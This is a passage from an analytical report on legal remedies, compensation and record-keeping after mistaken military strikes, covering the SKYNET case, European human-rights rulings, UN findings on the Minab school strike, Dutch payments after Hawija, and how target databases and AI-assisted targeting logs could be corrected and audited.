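One legal challenge concerned the output of a machine-learning program. In 2015 The Intercept published a leaked presentation on SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who moved like terrorist couriers. The presentation used Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as an example of someone the program had flagged. Zaidan had met militants to interview them. He and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in Syria, asked a court to remove them from the list of people the US planned to kill.

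In 2018 a judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because a SKYNET result did not show that he was on a kill list. The judge let Kareem's claim proceed but dismissed it in 2019 after the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the attacks. Zaidan had better evidence of how a program had classified him than most people whom software marks as suspects will ever have, but he still couldn't show that anyone had acted on it.

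### Human-rights courts and the duty to investigate

The European Court of Human Rights can find a violation and award compensation against any of its 46 member states, but only if the victim was within that state's jurisdiction. Usually, the state must have controlled the territory or had the person in its power. In 2001 the court rejected a claim over NATO's bombing of the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, because bombing people did not bring them under the attackers' jurisdiction.

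The duty to investigate can extend further. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters stole two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the tankers became stuck on a sandbank. Early the next morning, American aircraft bombed them on the orders of the German colonel Georg Klein. Klein relied on an informant who said only insurgents were there, but many villagers had come to collect fuel. The bombs killed dozens of people, including two of Abdul Hanan's sons, aged 8 and 12. No use of AI was reported.

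German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because Klein had believed that no civilians were present and so lacked the intent for a war crime. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths properly, even though Germany had not controlled the area. The court relied on special features of the case, because international humanitarian law and German law both required an investigation and the agreement with Afghanistan prevented Afghan authorities from prosecuting German soldiers.

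Hanan nevertheless lost, because the court found the German investigation adequate. The ruling entitles relatives to a serious inquiry but does not guarantee that it will examine every question they have. The prosecutors could close the case once they had established what Klein believed, without deciding whether the military should have had a better way to check an informant. An inquiry into an AI system would leave the same gap if it examined only whether the officer's belief was honest.

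The special features can also be hard to establish. The Chora claimants relied on similar arguments, including that Dutch prosecutors had looked into the case, but the court in The Hague found them insufficient and rejected the part of the claim about the investigation.

The European Court of Human Rights has changed its position on whether states have jurisdiction over people affected by their attacks. In January 2021, in a case about the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, it held that states generally do not exercise jurisdiction during active fighting for control of an area, because of the chaos. On 9 July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, it found that Russia did have jurisdiction over people affected by its attacks in Ukraine. It reasoned that years of planned attacks, intended to gain control over Ukrainian territory and people, were the opposite of chaos.

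That judgment concerned a mistaken identification, again with no reported use of AI. In July 2014 a missile from a Russian Buk launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The court thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but still held Russia responsible because nobody had taken proper steps to identify the target.

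It is unclear how much this helps people bombed by a Western coalition. The coalition in Iraq acted at the Iraqi government's request and was not trying to take the country, so its members could argue that the 2025 reasoning does not apply to them. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States in any case, and Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, ignores the court's judgments.

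### The UN findings on Minab

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its findings on the attack on the Minab school on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab attack, but Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

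The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the neighbouring naval compound. It also found that the school was clearly recognisable as civilian and found no evidence of military use, according to The Straits Times.

Anzalone's summary of the finding, that the US "intentionally targeted a school building", is easy to misunderstand, because someone can deliberately aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. The mission found recklessness about the risk that the building was a school, which fits its choice of indiscriminate attack as the crime. An attack can be indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, whereas the crime of intentionally attacking civilians is harder to prove against someone who thought the building was military.

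The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran noted in its 2025 report that "reasonable grounds to believe" is the usual standard for UN investigations. In practice, according to SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran*, this means that the evidence gives the allegation a credible basis and justifies further investigation. Meeting the standard does not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The mission could not compel the Pentagon to provide its files or witnesses.

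The United States rejected the report. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department noted that the US had withdrawn from the council and said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither reply, as reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, addressed how the school had become a target. Suspicion of the council has some basis, since Iran, China and Cuba had requested its urgent debate on the strike in March. But the same mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss as Iran's advocate.

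The findings are not binding. They are useful mainly because they preserve evidence for later proceedings and record an account that the US government can refute only with facts.

### Forcing the Pentagon to publish its own report

The Pentagon's investigators had access to the files and people that the UN mission lacked. They began work in March 2026, and officials said in October that their report had been nearly complete for several months. But advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth told staff they intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

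More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October to demand answers about civilian deaths in Iran. A letter from members of the minority party has no legal force, but two provisions drafted for the annual defence bill could create legal obligations if enacted. The House committee's version, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft would also seek the release of reports on other incidents of civilian harm. In mid-October, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a common text.

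The House version is weak because its 30 days start only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon decides when that is. The provision also sends the report to a committee, which might keep it secret. A stronger provision would set a calendar date and require a public version that explains any deletions.

Anyone, including journalists and relatives, can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, though officials can withhold classified material. The New York Times used requests and lawsuits under the act to obtain more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of civilian harm, which it published in 2021. This took years, so the act is better suited to finding patterns than to giving one family a quick answer.

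### The limits of international courts

The International Criminal Court can imprison individuals, but unless the UN Security Council refers a situation to it, it can try only crimes committed by nationals of a member state or on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction. Iraq and the United States are not members. The court could therefore prosecute a Dutch officer for a coalition strike in Iraq, because the Netherlands is a member, but not an American who planned the same strike.

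Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for events on its territory, including past ones. The government has a strong reason not to, because the prosecutor could then also investigate the crimes against humanity that the UN mission accuses Iranian officials of committing. Even if Iran took that risk, the prosecutor would have to charge the Minab strike as another crime, probably an intentional attack on civilians, because the Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That charge would face the dispute over recklessness. The court must also leave a case to national authorities if they are genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

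The International Criminal Court can award victims money only after it convicts someone. After convicting the militia leader Germain Katanga, it awarded 297 victims a symbolic $250 each, along with collective help such as housing and education.

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there after an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655. But a friendship treaty that gave the court jurisdiction over some disputes between the two countries ended in 2019, so Iran would now need another treaty or American consent to sue.

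### Damages, voluntary payments and community projects

Victims of military attacks can receive money in different ways. A court can award damages, which a state must pay because it broke the law. A state can make an ex gratia payment, which is a voluntary payment that admits no liability. It can also fund projects for a whole community. The amounts vary enormously:

| Event | Form of payment | Amount |
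|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Settlement between states, without admission of liability | $300,000 for each wage earner killed, $150,000 for each other Iranian victim |
| Srebrenica, 1995 | Dutch scheme that followed a court ruling | €15,000 for a widow, €10,000 for other eligible relatives |
| Tankers near Kunduz, 2009 | Ex gratia payments by Germany | $5,000 for each of about 100 people killed or seriously injured |
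| Basim Razzo's family in Mosul, 2015 | Ex gratia offer by the United States | $15,000, which Razzo refused |
| Hawija, 2015 | Dutch community projects | Almost €4.5 million spent and about €10 million promised |

The victims' losses do not explain these differences. Iran's government had a case before an international court and could negotiate for the families, while the Afghan families had much less bargaining power. Hanan and other relatives sued in Germany for more than the voluntary payment, but the country's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that German law on compensation for officials' misconduct does not cover combat abroad.

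PAX reports that survivors in Hawija wanted a public apology to the people directly affected and individual compensation to rebuild their lives. The government has apologised but has never paid individual victims. The first two projects ended in 2022 and 2023, and the ministry was still designing the rest in May 2026, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Reactie BOOS-uitzending over Hawija, april 2026* (2026).

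Together the finished and promised projects are worth about €14.5 million. That would be roughly €170,000 for each of 85 deaths, but only about €2,000 for each of the 7,200 homes and businesses that the explosion reportedly damaged. Community projects such as hospital improvements can help many people whose losses are hard to document. They do little for those who have moved away, as the Socialist MP Dobbe pointed out in the June debate. Another MP, Van Baarle, said that many residents saw nothing of the projects.

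Shortly before the summer recess, parliament passed a motion asking the government to examine limited payments to well-documented victims. One such victim is Abdullah Rashid Saleh, who lost his wife, a niece and five children. The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, declined to carry out the motion, first in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Reactie motie lid Piri (PRO), juni 2026* (2026) and again in answers to parliament on 31 August.

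The minister's main reason is that the attack was lawful, so the state is responsible for the consequences but not liable for them. That explains why the Netherlands need not pay damages, but it does not rule out an ex gratia payment, which is meant to help people without admitting liability. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026) also fears that individual payments would lead future victims of lawful attacks to expect the same. This is a more serious concern for a government that plans to keep taking part in air campaigns.

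However, the government has made exceptions. It made individual payments in Afghanistan, which it says was different because it was a reconstruction mission. It also offered money to relatives of people killed in two strikes in Mosul because the targets turned out not to be military. There is a reason to treat Mosul and Hawija differently, since the targets were wrongly identified only in Mosul. But the families in Hawija were no more connected to ISIS than those in Mosul, and paying only for mistaken targets gives a government another reason not to admit that a target was a mistake.

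The practical objections are weaker. The government says that after so many years it can hardly establish who suffered which damage, or exclude ISIS sympathisers, as another parliamentary motion demands. According to Dobbe, a compensation office in Kirkuk has information on victims, and the Iraqi organisation Ashor has compiled files with PAX and Utrecht University. *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Dobbe (SP)* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026) explains that the ministry had taken no steps towards individual payments because the cabinet had decided against them in 2020. The ministry therefore never tested whether the files were good enough.

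Former defence minister Brekelmans gave another reason during his visit in January. He said Dutch law does not allow individual payments for everyone affected, Shafaq News reports. His successor's letters describe the refusal as a policy choice and do not mention such a legal bar.

The minister also thinks it would be unfair to pay only people with documents. Some claimants did lose their official papers in the explosion. But a scheme could accept witnesses or hospital records as proof, so the missing papers are a better argument for flexible rules than for paying nobody.

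Some members of parliament supported the refusal on broader grounds. Nanninga, of the right-wing party JA21, wanted to end a political dispute that had left pilots feeling accused for ten years. Boon, of the PVV, blamed ISIS for building a bomb factory among civilians and said that destroying it had saved more lives than it took. Even if Boon is right, that does not settle who should bear the losses, because the people the attack protected were mostly not those whose houses it destroyed.

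### A shared fund that pays without proof of fault

Allies could agree before an operation to compensate every civilian it harms, whether or not anyone broke the law. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a related scheme, which she calls "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. A 2009 Iraqi law compensates victims of terrorism, war operations and military mistakes.

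Such a fund would be particularly useful when AI was involved in the identification, because a family would need to show only that the operation had harmed them. They would not need to show which state's data were wrong, what the program had calculated, or whether an officer should have noticed, which are the facts survivors are least able to obtain. Relatives could receive money within months, even if investigators and courts took longer to establish who was at fault. A government that has to pay anyway would also have less financial reason to deny that the victims were civilians.

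NATO set a modest precedent in 2010, when it adopted non-binding guidelines for its operation in Afghanistan that encouraged members to acknowledge civilian harm promptly and offer payments regardless of legal liability. Each member still made its own payments. The Dutch ministry's policy is to follow a coalition's compensation rules if they exist and otherwise to decide case by case, so a common rule could have changed what happened after Hawija.

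Payments for deaths would probably be manageable. The coalition against ISIS has acknowledged at least 1,437 civilian deaths, and Airwars estimates at least 8,000. At a hypothetical $50,000 per death, payments would total about $72 million on the coalition's count or $400 million on Airwars's. The United States alone was spending about $13.6 million a day on operations against ISIS by mid-2017, so the lower total equals about five days of that spending and the higher about a month. Injuries and destroyed property would add a great deal, as the thousands of damaged buildings in Hawija suggest.

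A more difficult objection is that splitting the bill among many allies, like shared liability, gives each state less reason to be careful. The fund could avoid most of this problem by paying the family first and then charging a larger share to whichever state ignored a warning, supplied an undated record or skipped a feasible check. The allies would have to settle any dispute over fault among themselves after the family had been paid.

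Governments also worry about false claims and about money reaching enemy fighters. Both risks are real, especially where an armed group controls the local records. Iraqi courts and aid organisations have experience checking such claims, and a fund could publish its standard of proof in advance. It would still approve some false claims and reject some valid ones, and its members would have to accept paying a few undeserving people if the alternative is to exclude everyone from a town that ISIS once held.

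Finally, a state can pay compensation instead of explaining what happened. It might also find it cheaper to pay for wrong identifications than to prevent them, particularly if the victims are poor and the sums small. Not every family wants money, as some of the relatives in Mosul made clear. A fund should therefore not require families to give up the right to sue, and each payment should come with a written statement of which forces attacked, what they believed the target was, and whether they still believe it.

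## How an identification is corrected once it is known to be wrong

A government can apologise for a mistaken strike and pay the victims without changing the target entry that led to it. Other databases may have copied the entry by then, and another crew could still receive it. Correcting an identification involves four separate tasks:

- stop any attack that relies on it;
- change the source record, from which other systems take their information;
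- change every copy, every ranking calculated from it and every allied system that received it;
- find other identifications that went wrong in the same way.

If the mistake has already harmed people, a full correction also acknowledges the harm, but acknowledgement alone completes none of the four tasks. In March 2026 the Dutch government apologised for the strike on the block of flats in Mosul and offered the relatives money. There was no reported use of AI in that strike. The apology and offer did not oblige Central Command to change its files. Six months earlier, Central Command had repeated its finding that the strike had probably not killed civilians.

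Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the Minab strike, but by September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World.

### One correction in a shared system

Suppose an analyst in State A compares two satellite images and sees that a building recorded as a barracks now has ambulances outside and a red crescent on its roof. The building is on a three-state coalition's target list, and State C plans to bomb it in two days. The example is invented, but most of the obstacles in the table resemble ones investigators or auditors have described.

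| Step | What has to happen | How the correction can stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The analyst's note | The note reaches the staff who manage the building's record | It stays in an image-analysis program with no link to the target database |
| 2. State A's database | An authorised editor checks the note and changes "barracks" to "clinic" | Only a few offices may edit the record, and they have a backlog |
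| 3. Release to the coalition | State A sends the new label to the shared platform | The image is secret, so the whole note stays on A's own network |
| 4. The shared platform | Staff take the building off the target list, put it on the no-strike list and recalculate the ranking | The label changes, but the ranking and the target folder do not |
| 5. The allies' lists | States B and C replace their own copies | C's planners are using a copy they downloaded last week |
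| 6. The next model | The developer removes the old label from the training data | The new version learns the old label and flags the building again |

The analyst cannot wait for all of this when the attack is two days away. The coalition needs a separate hold message that goes directly to everyone who has the building on a list. The message can warn that the building may be a clinic and leave out the secret image. Someone then has to confirm or lift the hold by a deadline, or doubtful holds would pile up and planners would start to ignore them.

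Each handover also adds a chance of failure. If each of the first five steps works nine times in ten, about 59 per cent of corrections reach C's list. Suppose every recipient must confirm receipt, and the sender retries once if no confirmation arrives. If the second attempt is as reliable as the first, each step works 99 times in 100 and about 95 per cent of corrections get through.

Old labels can also return through reports that allied analysts based on the platform's own entry, so staff need to know which reports relied on that entry.

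Staff should mark the old entry as withdrawn, with a date and a reason, instead of erasing it. If C has already bombed the clinic, investigators will need to see what its planners saw. Staff would also need to restore the earlier version if the correction turned out to be wrong.

### The American target database

At Minab, the correction apparently stalled at the first step, the analyst's 2019 note. The Decoder reports that at least two American intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database, so other notes may have stalled at the same step.

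More than five years before the strike, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that that database, MIDB, could not store all the information that forces needed or use machine learning. Hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations systems were connected to MIDB, so a wrong label in it could spread widely.

In 2018, the Defense Intelligence Agency began developing the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB, and planned only limited improvements to MIDB in the meantime. MARS was supposed to take in data automatically, include publicly available information and detect anomalies. Its future users also asked to see how activity at a site changes over time, which could help reveal that a barracks has become a school.

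GAO's list of risks covers several of the places where a correction can stall:

- **Who may edit.** Only certain offices could change MIDB records on a given subject. The agency wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records in MARS, but GAO found it unclear how staff would check all these changes in time.
- **Secrecy.** Classification rules already made it hard to share new kinds of data with allies, and GAO expected the much larger amount of data in MARS to make this worse.
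- **Connections.** Hundreds of systems had to work with MARS, and some would take a long time to modify. One early estimate put the cost of modernising just three targeting systems to take full advantage of it at $155 million.
- **Bandwidth.** Units in the field might have too slow a connection for a web-based system. Such units would probably keep local copies, which can go out of date.

Wider editing rights might have let the analyst in 2019 correct the school's entry directly, but they would also let a hurried analyst introduce a new error. A reasonable compromise would let anyone add a dated note of doubt, visible to every user of the record, while only the record's managers could change the label.

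GAO's one recommendation was a full plan for involving the organisations that would use MARS, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed. In 2023 the Defense Intelligence Agency's director expected MARS to reach full capability in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* reports that the head of the programme later gave the date as early 2026, after which MIDB would close. After the Minab strike, the Los Angeles Times found that the transition to MARS was years behind schedule.

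MARS might not have saved the school even if it had arrived on time. The analyst's tool would still have needed a link to MARS, and somebody would have had to act on the note.

A command can also review old entries without new software. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that the military should review its target lists periodically and more closely (TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026)). If a command has 20,000 fixed sites on file and a proper check takes half an hour, checking them all once a year would take 10,000 hours, or full-time work for about six analysts. A command that waits until the week before a war is unlikely to find enough qualified people.

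### The checking tools built after Minab

Palantir's new tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a Bloomberg source cited by Hindustan Times. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian account of Bloomberg's reporting, states that Central Command also had dozens of changes made to Maven, added public data sources to track civilians more precisely and now uses AI to help establish what a building is for. It adds that some officials and experts privately see a high risk of another strike like the one on a school in Iran.

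Human reviewers normally look at a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images. But reviewers who do not have an older image beside the new one may see nothing odd about a wall or an entrance, and so may never ask. Software that automatically compares images for every target could remove this weakness in the older procedure, because the comparison would not require a reviewer to notice something first.

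The danger is that people will check less carefully because they expect the tool to find the mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 approved targets are wrong and human reviewers working alone catch half of them. If the tool and the reviewers miss errors independently of each other, then

wrong targets left = 10 × (1 − share the tool catches) × (1 − share of the rest that people catch).

| Situation | Tool catches | People catch, of the rest | Wrong targets left |
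|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0% | 50% | 5 |
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 60% | 50% | 2 |
| Good tool, reviewers who stop looking | 60% | 0% | 4 |
| Weak tool, reviewers who stop looking | 40% | 0% | 6 |

In this example, if people become careless, the good tool still leaves fewer wrong targets than before, but the weak one leaves more. Central Command therefore needs to know what share of wrong records its tools catch. The public has no figures on how many records the tools have checked or how many errors they missed.

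It would be better to test the tools on old mistakes their developers have never seen, mixed with sound records. Testing them on the Minab entry would not be enough, because the developers knew about that case. The screen should also state what the tool compared and when, because a reviewer who reads "no image since 2019" is less likely to mistake the absence of a warning for approval.

Public data bring a further risk because an enemy can falsify them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns of synthetic images and forged documents. It also reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined signals intelligence with open-source data.

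Under a sensible rule, a website or business listing could be enough to pause an attack, but never enough by itself to make something a target. If public data alone could make something a target, a forged post about a real school might get children killed. An armed group could exploit the rule by creating a fake listing for a school at an arms depot, but a recent image or another source would often expose it.

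### Finding other mistakes of the same kind

After a wrong identification, a force needs to find other entries with the same cause of error. After Minab, it could search for sites whose buildings have changed since someone last checked their labels, or for analysts' notes that never reached MIDB. TimesLIVE reports that the school belonged to a network of 59 schools with links to the Revolutionary Guard. The other 58 would be an obvious place to start, since some may also stand on or near military land.

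*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. It also reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. An audit would therefore have many strikes to examine.

Commanders would resist halting a whole campaign because of one mistake, especially while the enemy is attacking their bases. A narrower rule could suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected cause of the mistake, such as fixed sites that haven't been checked recently, and let strikes continue on missile launchers that drones are watching live. This works only if staff can sort targets by the age and origin of the evidence. If the fault lies in a model, they also need to know which version produced each identification. The US military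 has said it cannot tell which of its airstrikes used AI, so at present it could not reliably find the other targets affected by a faulty model.

### The record an investigator needs

To reconstruct an identification, an investigator needs at least the following:

| What to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their dates and original sources | Whether the information was old, or one source counted twice |
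| Model version and settings | Which other identifications may have the same fault |
| The confidence score, as the user saw it | Whether the user had a sign of doubt |
| Alternatives shown | Whether the software also offered "clinic", further down the list |
| The reviewer's identity, the time spent and the sources opened | Whether anyone examined the evidence before approving |
| Objections, and the answers to them | Who knew of a problem and who decided to go ahead |
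| Later corrections, with every recipient | Which systems may still have the old label |

The system has to save the data behind an identification at the time of the decision, because anyone who opens the database a year later will see what it contains then. The unit that carried out the attack should not be able to edit the log. Each state that carries out attacks also needs its own copy, or it may have to ask an ally for the evidence when its own courts demand it, as in the Hawija lawsuit.

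Time spent is the least reliable of these items because an officer can leave a file open while doing something else. It is better evidence that a review was very short than that it was careful.

### The Hawija video

A Dutch case with no reported use of AI shows that people must be able to find a record after it is saved. On the morning of 3 June 2015, a few hours after the bombing of the ISIS factory in Hawija, a Dutch F-16 filmed the damage. Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026) traces what happened to the 4-minute, 25-second video. Staff saved it in the folder for the previous night's attack, and copies of the folder later went to the air bases at Leeuwarden and Volkel.

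The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, also known as the Sorgdrager Commission, asked for the video repeatedly over a year and a half. In November 2022 the ministry answered that it did not exist, because staff had considered it not worth keeping and new data had overwritten it. Yet people at the ministry and the bases came close to it several times:

- In June 2022 an official preparing the state's defence in the lawsuit asked Leeuwarden for everything on the attack except the "weapon system video", which he already had. He also asked about the next morning's flight. The person who collected the files most probably took the exception to cover the whole video folder and left it out.
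- In March 2023 somebody at Volkel opened the folder that contained the video. A small system file preserved the date but not the person, and the Brouwer commission never found out who it was.
- Around the same time, an employee who was compiling a list of Dutch strikes came across the video but did not know that anyone was looking for it.
- In January 2025 the defence minister watched a compilation with 26 seconds of the footage in it, and nobody recognised them. Two weeks later the minister asked at Volkel whether other relevant images existed. Staff repeated that the video was gone, although the building they were in had a copy.

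On 27 March 2025, the Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament that a new search had found the video at Leeuwarden within the previous 24 hours (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025).

The Brouwer commission found no deliberate concealment and thought the footage had limited military value because an American drone had taken better pictures. The main harm was to public trust and to the inquiry. The Sorgdrager Commission had finished its work without this important source and then had to reopen its investigation and revise several conclusions.

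The missing video also prompted an inquiry that cleared the commander of the Dutch detachment of wrongdoing. He had telephoned the ministry within hours of the bombing to warn of possible civilian casualties, but he did not mention them on the written form about the attack. The investigators considered the form correct because the practice was to write down only what someone had observed. Of more than 500 such forms from 2014 to 2016, only one mentioned suspected civilian casualties, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026).

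Even a complete archive of these forms would therefore have been misleading. A log for AI-supported targeting needs a separate place for suspicions, where an officer can write "possibly people living here" without having to prove it.

### The Dutch inquiry into mission archives

After the video turned up, the defence minister asked the Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed, which supervises government archives, to examine how the ministry keeps records of missions. The inspectorate reviewed 49 internal instructions and concluded in *Missiearchivering* that they do not ensure complete or accessible archives. The instructions contain no single definition of a mission archive, and some assign the same duty to different people. They often treat information as outside the Archives Act when the act covers it.

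The inspectorate's findings on multinational missions matter most for shared targeting. The instructions do not make clear that the Dutch minister is responsible for information that Dutch personnel write or send during such missions, including NATO missions. As a result, the ministry may be unable to account for what its personnel did. The inspectorate reads the act as covering everything the ministry creates or receives for a deployment. This probably includes a target ranking that an allied platform sends to a Dutch officer, but it is less clear whether it includes one the officer only views on an ally's screen.

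Ministerie van Defensie (2026) accepted all the recommendations in June 2026. The ministry had already ordered three sweeps of its sites for stray mission data and begun making records from four missions searchable, including those from Iraq. The inspectorate is now examining the information systems and older archives, and expects to report in the first half of 2027.

### What procurement rules require

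Software will keep the right records only if somebody specifies them, preferably before the purchase. Lugo and Davis list 20 policy and guidance documents that American teams may use when they buy software. They found that the core rules clearly support cybersecurity and developing software in stages, but offer weak or no direction on how to trace a model's origins, manage its training data, decide when to retrain it or respond when its performance declines. Supplementary guidance fills some of these gaps, and teams may do better or worse in practice than the documents suggest.

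Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the existing process for buying software. They also discuss a "bill of materials" for AI, which lists the data and training settings behind a model. With this list, a force that corrects a label could find which model versions were trained on the old one.

A contract can go further than the record-keeping rules in the Senate committee's draft defence bill. It can require logs that the buyer can read without the supplier's help, and notice of every change to the model. Before accepting the product, the buyer could change the label on a dummy record and measure how long the change takes to reach every copy of the record and every ranking that uses it. If an allied list still has the old label a day later, the buyer will have found the fault before it can cause a mistaken strike.

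### Secrecy, storage and speed

A detailed log is a valuable target for spies because it could reveal which sources a force relies on and which objects its software misidentifies. Allies may also refuse to put their intelligence into a record that others can read. The shared log could instead contain only the date, the type of source, a reference number and a digital fingerprint, while each state keeps its own details. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the state's original file, and it no longer matches if somebody alters the file. Investigators would still need the supplying state's permission to read the details, but they could tell whether the state had changed them.

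Logs may also discourage frank comments if officers fear that a written doubt will be used against a colleague. But a missing record can hurt the state too, as the Dutch government found in the Chora case.

Storage is a relatively small problem. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 identifications a day and each log entry, with a few small images, takes up 5 megabytes. A year of entries would need about 18 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Video needs much more space. At 3 gigabytes an hour, a hundred drones filming around the clock would produce about 2,600 terabytes a year. A force could keep the footage from the minutes around each identification and delete most of the rest, provided nobody has reported harm in the area.

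The most serious objection to logging is speed. Critics warned at the hearing Oliverio covered that human checks may already be too slow for AI targeting. Most logging takes no time from the user, because the software can save its inputs, version and output automatically. The reviewer would only have to add a sentence on why the target is valid. This takes perhaps 20 seconds, or less than six hours for 1,000 targets, spread over the whole staff. When a missile is approaching, the crew can write its reasons afterwards.
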